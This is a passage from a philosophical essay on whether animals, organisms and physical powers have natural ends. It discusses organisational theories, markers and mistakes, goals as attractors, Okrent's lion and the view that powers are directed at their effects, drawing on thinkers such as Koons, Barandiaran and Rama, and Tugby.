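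Swampman's heart would therefore have a function from its first beat. In *Design and Teleology*, the American philosopher Robert Koons gives a less fanciful reason for wanting a theory with this result. He imagines Sim, the first vertebrate with the brain structures responsible for consciousness. If those structures can support consciousness only once they have a selected function, Sim was not conscious, because selection had not yet favoured the new structures. Sim's children would have been conscious, although their brains worked just as Sim's had. This is hard to believe, though anyone willing to say that Swampman wants nothing could accept it.

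Organisational theories have more trouble with faults. Suppose a woman's heart loses half its strength. If she becomes breathless and her legs swell, her body evidently depends on more blood than it is getting, so an organisational theorist can say that her heart is failing. But suppose the rest of her body adjusted so that every organ could maintain itself on the weaker flow. On Neander's definition, the heart would still be failing to do what earlier hearts did. An organisational theorist seems committed to saying that nothing is wrong with it. Cardiologists would probably disagree, but that may even be the better answer.

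### Flames and storms

A candle flame melts the wax beneath it, and the liquid climbs the wick and turns into the vapour that burns. The flame's heat also makes air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane also sustains itself. Moist air rises, its vapour condenses and releases heat, and the heat lifts more air, which draws in more moisture from the sea. If sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would cease to exist without it, then wax seems to matter to the flame and warm water to the hurricane.

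Few people would accept that whirlpools have ends because they maintain themselves. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) note that Mayr thought purposiveness and function distinguish biological phenomena from physical and chemical ones. Barandiaran and Rama agree that whirlpools and similar structures maintain themselves, but say that organisms also produce their own parts and separate themselves from their surroundings, for example by making a membrane.

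Other organisational accounts, including *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, use the term "closure of constraints". A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an artery channels blood. An organism's constraints depend on one another. For example, the blood that an artery carries feeds the cells that repair the artery. A flame, by contrast, doesn't make its own wick. A hurricane is a less clear case, because its ring of cloud helps to channel the air that sustains the ring. Storms may therefore have some closure, though much less than organisms have.

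One could still ask why more mutual dependence should ever amount to an end. Part of the answer is that when a thing has distinct parts, one can fail while the others work. A rat's kidneys can fail while its heart beats normally, but a flame only burns or goes out, and no part of it can fail on its own. That is a good reason to say that organs have functions and flames don't, but the animal reply is about the whole rat and its walk to the dish, not its organs.

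### From needing food to looking for it

*Living systems* objects that the way organisms interact with their surroundings does not justify the teleological terms that enactivists apply to them. A rat will die if it gets no food, but it doesn't follow that it walks in order to get some.

What an animal needs can differ from what its behaviour is directed at. People need oxygen, but the urge to breathe comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, so someone who enters a room full of nitrogen may faint without feeling short of breath. Rats will work for saccharin, which doesn't nourish them.

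The need could still be relevant to the end if it influenced what the animal did. A hungry rat looks for food and a full one usually stops, but even here the influence is indirect. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, point out that nutrients take hours to reach an animal's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Instead, a stretched stomach and several hormones help to end the meal, and a smell may have started the search for it. Hill and colleagues call these markers, which are physical signs that an action is or may be needed.

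Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the tiny cells that start a clot, can't detect a wound directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein exposed to the blood when a vessel tears. The same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery can start a clot where there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery. Hill and colleagues count this as a mistake, like a fly's attraction to the food-like smell of a Venus flytrap. They add that a chemically very different marker would do just as well if it led to equally prompt and reliable clotting, while a slightly different one might be fatal. Whether a response is correct therefore depends on whether it helps to stop bleeding, and the marker's chemistry matters only as far as it affects that.

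This distinguishes what a system responds to from what it is directed at, which persistence and plasticity could not do for the torpedo. But Hill and colleagues take it as agreed that organisms have goals such as getting food and avoiding predators, and say they know of no argument to the contrary. William James's remark that survival is only an onlooker's hypothesis comes close to such an argument.

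Organisational theories can explain why a clot in an undamaged artery is a mistake, since the rest of the body depends on the blood that the clot holds back. Combining the two approaches gives the animal reply a better account of what it is to be directed at an end. The animal needs something, it responds to signs of that thing or of its own lack, and these responses tend to get it what it needs. A hungry rat meets all these conditions, and the bacterium moving toward sugar probably does too. A thermostat doesn't, because a cold room does it no harm, and neither does a torpedo, because it has no need to hit anything.

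On this account the end is nourishment, because the rat's body depends on it. But the experiments on lever pressing suggest that a rat works for food it has liked. The need for food may therefore explain what eating is for without explaining what the rat wants.

### Goals in the organisation of behaviour

Barandiaran and Rama try to explain more specific goals. They start from the idea, common in robotics and neuroscience, that a goal is an attractor, a state toward which a system tends from a range of starting points, as the ball in the bowl does. They point out that this is not enough, because wherever an animal ended up would count as its goal. It could then never fail to reach its goal, and death would be a goal, as DiFrisco and Gawne also objected. The ball also stays at the bottom of the bowl, whereas someone who has finished a drink goes on to do something else.

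They propose that a goal is an attractor that disappears once the agent reaches it, and that it belongs to a network of other goals. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest finds none in the fridge or the pantry, and the shop doesn't have the right brand, so the guest gets it from a café and then has to find the glass. The drink is partly a means to feeling at ease with other people, which helps to maintain the web of habits that makes the guest behave as he or she does. On this account, the self-maintaining system is an organisation of movement and perception, which depends on the body but has conditions of its own.

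Barandiaran and Rama count behaviour as goal-directed only if the goal shapes it from the start. For example, someone who finds a fifty-euro note in the street was not walking there in order to find it. The agent must also be able to make up for disturbances or try another way, and success or failure must affect what it does next.

They apply this to a mistake that infants make between 8 and 12 months old. An experimenter hides a toy in one place several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it somewhere else while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant searches in the old place. If a goal were simply the state that a system tends to reach, the old hiding place would be the goal and the infant would have succeeded. Barandiaran and Rama say that the infant is trying to get the toy, but that a habit of reaching to one place has overridden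 the memory of where the toy went. Infants do better when allowed to stand for the later trials, which is some evidence that the habit is tied to their posture.

Barandiaran and Rama also cite evidence that infants look more at other people right after searching in the wrong place, as if they had expected to find the toy there. Some infants then go straight on to search in the right place, though Barandiaran and Rama know this only from conversations with experimenters. This deserves a proper study, because what an agent does after failing is good evidence of an end it never reached. The same method might show whether a dog pawing at a locked door was trying to get out.

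A computer program could also try again after failing. Barandiaran and Rama reply that failure makes no difference to a machine that only follows its designers' goals, whereas an animal's habits depend on one another to last. They compare a habit to a stream that deepens its bed and so stays in it. The comparison fits, but it doesn't help their case, because streams don't try to stay in their beds. Barandiaran and Rama themselves say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and they rely on a web of habits being different. As with flames and storms, it is hard to say why greater complexity should make that difference.

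### Dying to mate

A male redback spider often somersaults onto the female's fangs during mating, and she often eats him. Male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, die after a single breeding season. This behaviour seems as clearly directed at an end as looking for food does, but the end can't be staying alive. In *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, Marcos (2023) criticises Jonas for saying nothing about reproduction. Hill and colleagues accept that self-sacrifice is not aimed at the animal's own survival and suggest that an explanation could appeal to the survival of its colony, but redbacks don't live in colonies.

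An organisational theorist could say that a line of parents and offspring maintains itself, with each generation producing the next. The male's somersault would then help to maintain that line. But his offspring don't exist yet, and the theory was supposed to explain functions by what depends on what at present. If the theorist has to cite how mating kept spiders going over many generations, the theory becomes much more like the theory of selected functions.

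Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life. Staying alive is only part of that way of life, which for a salmon can include a last journey upstream to spawn. This is a natural description of salmon, but bears catch many of them on the journey, and the theory needs to explain why spawning belongs to their way of life and being eaten does not.

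The animal reply does not have to cover these cases, because it requires only one kind of end in nature. Self-maintenance explains the search for food better than it explains mating.

### Okrent's lion

The presupposition argument uses the existence of desires to show that there are ends. The American philosopher Mark Okrent argues that animals must have ends before they can have desires. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, he asks how a lion differs from an iron bar. Both respond to their surroundings, and the bar does so more reliably. It rusts whenever there is water vapour in the air, while a lion that sees a buffalo may crouch, circle round it or go back to sleep.

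Okrent thinks the lion is different because its responses help it to reach a goal. If it is hunting and the buffalo is upwind, it hides in long grass. If the buffalo is downwind, hiding is less likely to work, so the lion may move round instead. He concludes that a response can be a perception only in a thing that has goals.

Lions don't always hunt, so when one does, something in it must explain why. Okrent says this is the desire to catch a buffalo. A desire by its nature helps explain why an agent acts for the end it does, so nothing that never acts for an end can have desires. He also holds that nothing can act for an end unless it mostly gets what it needs to stay alive. He therefore says that "there are no desires without natural ends", but he thinks plants and wasps have ends without desires. According to *Rational Animals*, a review of his 2007 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews,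 he thinks each kind of organism has an intrinsic goal, which may be survival or reproduction. On his account, an animal's behaviour has a more particular goal if that behaviour is a step by which animals of its kind typically achieve the intrinsic one.

Okrent then argues that human thought depends on goals of this sort. Philosophers influenced by Kant, such as Robert Brandom, hold that a creature acts for a reason only if it can put a rule into words and accept it. On this view, a lion has no real desires. But a rule doesn't settle how to apply it, and if applying one rule always required another, nobody could begin. Brandom answers that people first learn what is correct from how others respond to them, and Okrent thinks this must involve reward and punishment.

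He then argues that a reward must be something the learner wants or needs, so learners must have had goals before they had rules. If a reward were whatever makes a kind of behaviour more frequent, then whatever people did after training would be what the training taught them, and they couldn't get it wrong.

This is persuasive about learners, but it shows only that they already wanted or needed something, not that all their wants derive from what keeps them alive. The requirement that agents mostly succeed is also doubtful. A newly hatched fish may miss nearly everything it snaps at and starve within days, as may most of its siblings, but it was surely snapping in order to eat.

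The reviewer worries that Okrent defines beliefs and desires by their role in explanations, so that animals would have them only because people explain animals' behaviour in those terms. In the paper, Okrent describes his dog dropping a toy at his feet. He says it would be appropriate to explain this by the dog's wish to play, even if no one capable of giving that explanation had ever existed. Dennett gave a similar answer about patterns that nobody has noticed. But Okrent also holds that the dog's desires can explain its behaviour only if the dog has ends of its own.

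### Powers and their effects

If powers are directed at their effects, ends are far more common than any of these accounts allows. A power, or disposition, is something a thing can do under certain conditions, whether or not it ever does. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it never gets wet. Having a power seems to involve more than the fact that the thing would act a certain way under those conditions. Koons describes a woman wearing a bomb that would explode if she were in a certain mental state and received a certain stimulus. It is then false that she would respond to the stimulus in the usual way, yet as long as the bomb doesn't go off, her mind is the same as anyone else's, so she still seems to have the power to respond that way.

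The philosopher George Molnar argued in a 2003 book that a power is by nature directed at its effect. As Tugby explains, he called this physical intentionality because a power, like a thought, can be directed at something that never exists or happens. Someone can think about a unicorn although there are none, and salt can be directed at dissolving although it never dissolves. Molnar accepted that on this view even electrons have intentional states.

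Tugby reports several objections. One is that a power tends to produce its effect when triggered, but a belief about a unicorn doesn't tend to produce unicorns. Another is that thoughts can be about a thing under one description only. Oedipus, for example, wanted to marry Jocasta but didn't want to marry his mother, though they were the same person. Alexander Bird argues that powers lack this feature, which Rosenberg thought no physical relation could have.

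Molnar did claim another similarity. Someone can think of a glass as somewhere on the bar without thinking of it as in any particular place, and physicists can't predict exactly where an electron in certain experiments will land. But the electron does land in a particular place, whereas the thought leaves the place out. Molnar's comparison therefore gives the presupposition argument little support, because being directed at an effect may be quite different from being about something.

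Koons accepts Molnar's comparison and bases a theory of natural ends on it. He says that if a thing has the power to produce some effect in certain circumstances, then doing so is one of its natural functions. Electrons have the power to repel one another, so he thinks there was teleology before there was life. Feser takes a similar view of causes in general. Tugby quotes Feser's example of bear DNA, which points toward bears being large and furry but not toward their being good mascots for football teams.

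### Tugby's account of goals

Tugby adopts Nick Kroll's view that a disposition is a state directed at an end. When something triggers the disposition, either the effect happens at once or a process begins that would lead to it if nothing interfered. Tugby doesn't try to explain this directedness by anything more basic. He thinks that every power is directed at an end, but that being directed at a goal also requires persistence and plasticity. By this standard, a homing missile has a goal but a rolling marble doesn't. The standard is fairly low, and he thinks the water cycle may well meet it.

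The theory explains how a system can have a goal it never reaches. Tugby thinks that a system's goal is whatever its characteristic persistent and plastic powers are directed at, and that what it would do depends on its powers. On this view, a caged dog would leave if the door opened because its goal is to get out, not the other way round. Likewise, a bird that regularly fails to kill its prey may still have the power to kill it.

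Tugby argues that a power can be directed at an event that never happens because it is directed at a type of event, and types exist, as Plato thought, even if nothing ever belongs to them. The type "dissolving" would exist even if nothing had ever dissolved. He admits that impossible goals are harder to explain. Someone may try to make a spaceship go faster than light, but nothing seems to have the power to do that.

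### Directedness without error or need

On Koons's standard for success and failure, a thing is supposed to produce an effect in certain circumstances if its nature includes the power to do so. But salt that stays dry hasn't failed at anything, and an electron can't make a mistake. If it doesn't move away from another electron, some other force must be holding it in place, and the repulsion is still acting on it.

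A heart has the power to pump, but also to thump and, under enough pressure, to burst. Nobody thinks a heart is supposed to burst. Koons can say that bursting is not part of its nature, but then he needs some way of telling which powers are. A badly diseased heart raises the opposite difficulty, because it may have lost the power to pump but is still supposed to pump. He could answer that the heart belongs to an animal whose nature includes having a heart that pumps. That is plausible, but the animal's nature then provides the standard, and he would have to say what determines that nature.

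An electron doesn't need anything either. It continues to exist whether or not it ever repels another electron, whereas a rat that never finds food dies. A defender of powers could reply that the theory was only meant to explain directedness, not need. That is fair, since an end doesn't have to be good for the thing that has it. But an end that involves neither need nor error is much less than most people mean when they say that the rat crosses the box in order to eat.

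### What directed electrons would mean for the animal reply

If every power is directed at its effect, even an electron has ends that are not projections. The animal reply's conclusion would then be true, but a rat's search for food would be no special evidence for it.

The theory also gives the rat's walk too many ends. The floor has the power to wear down the rat's claws, so on this theory the walk is directed at worn claws as well as at food. Tugby can say that only getting to the food is a goal, because only that result comes about by many routes and despite disturbances. This is a good answer, but anyone can use those tests without believing that powers are directed at anything.

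Relying on powers would also make the animal reply easier to reject, because the reply started from what anyone can see a rat do, whereas the theory of powers is disputed. According to its main rivals, Tugby explains, properties do nothing by themselves and the laws of nature determine how things behave. If they are right, electrons are not directed at anything, but a hungry rat still goes to the dish from every corner of the box. A defender of the animal reply would do better to start from the fact that the rat, unlike an electron, needs the food and can go after the wrong thing.
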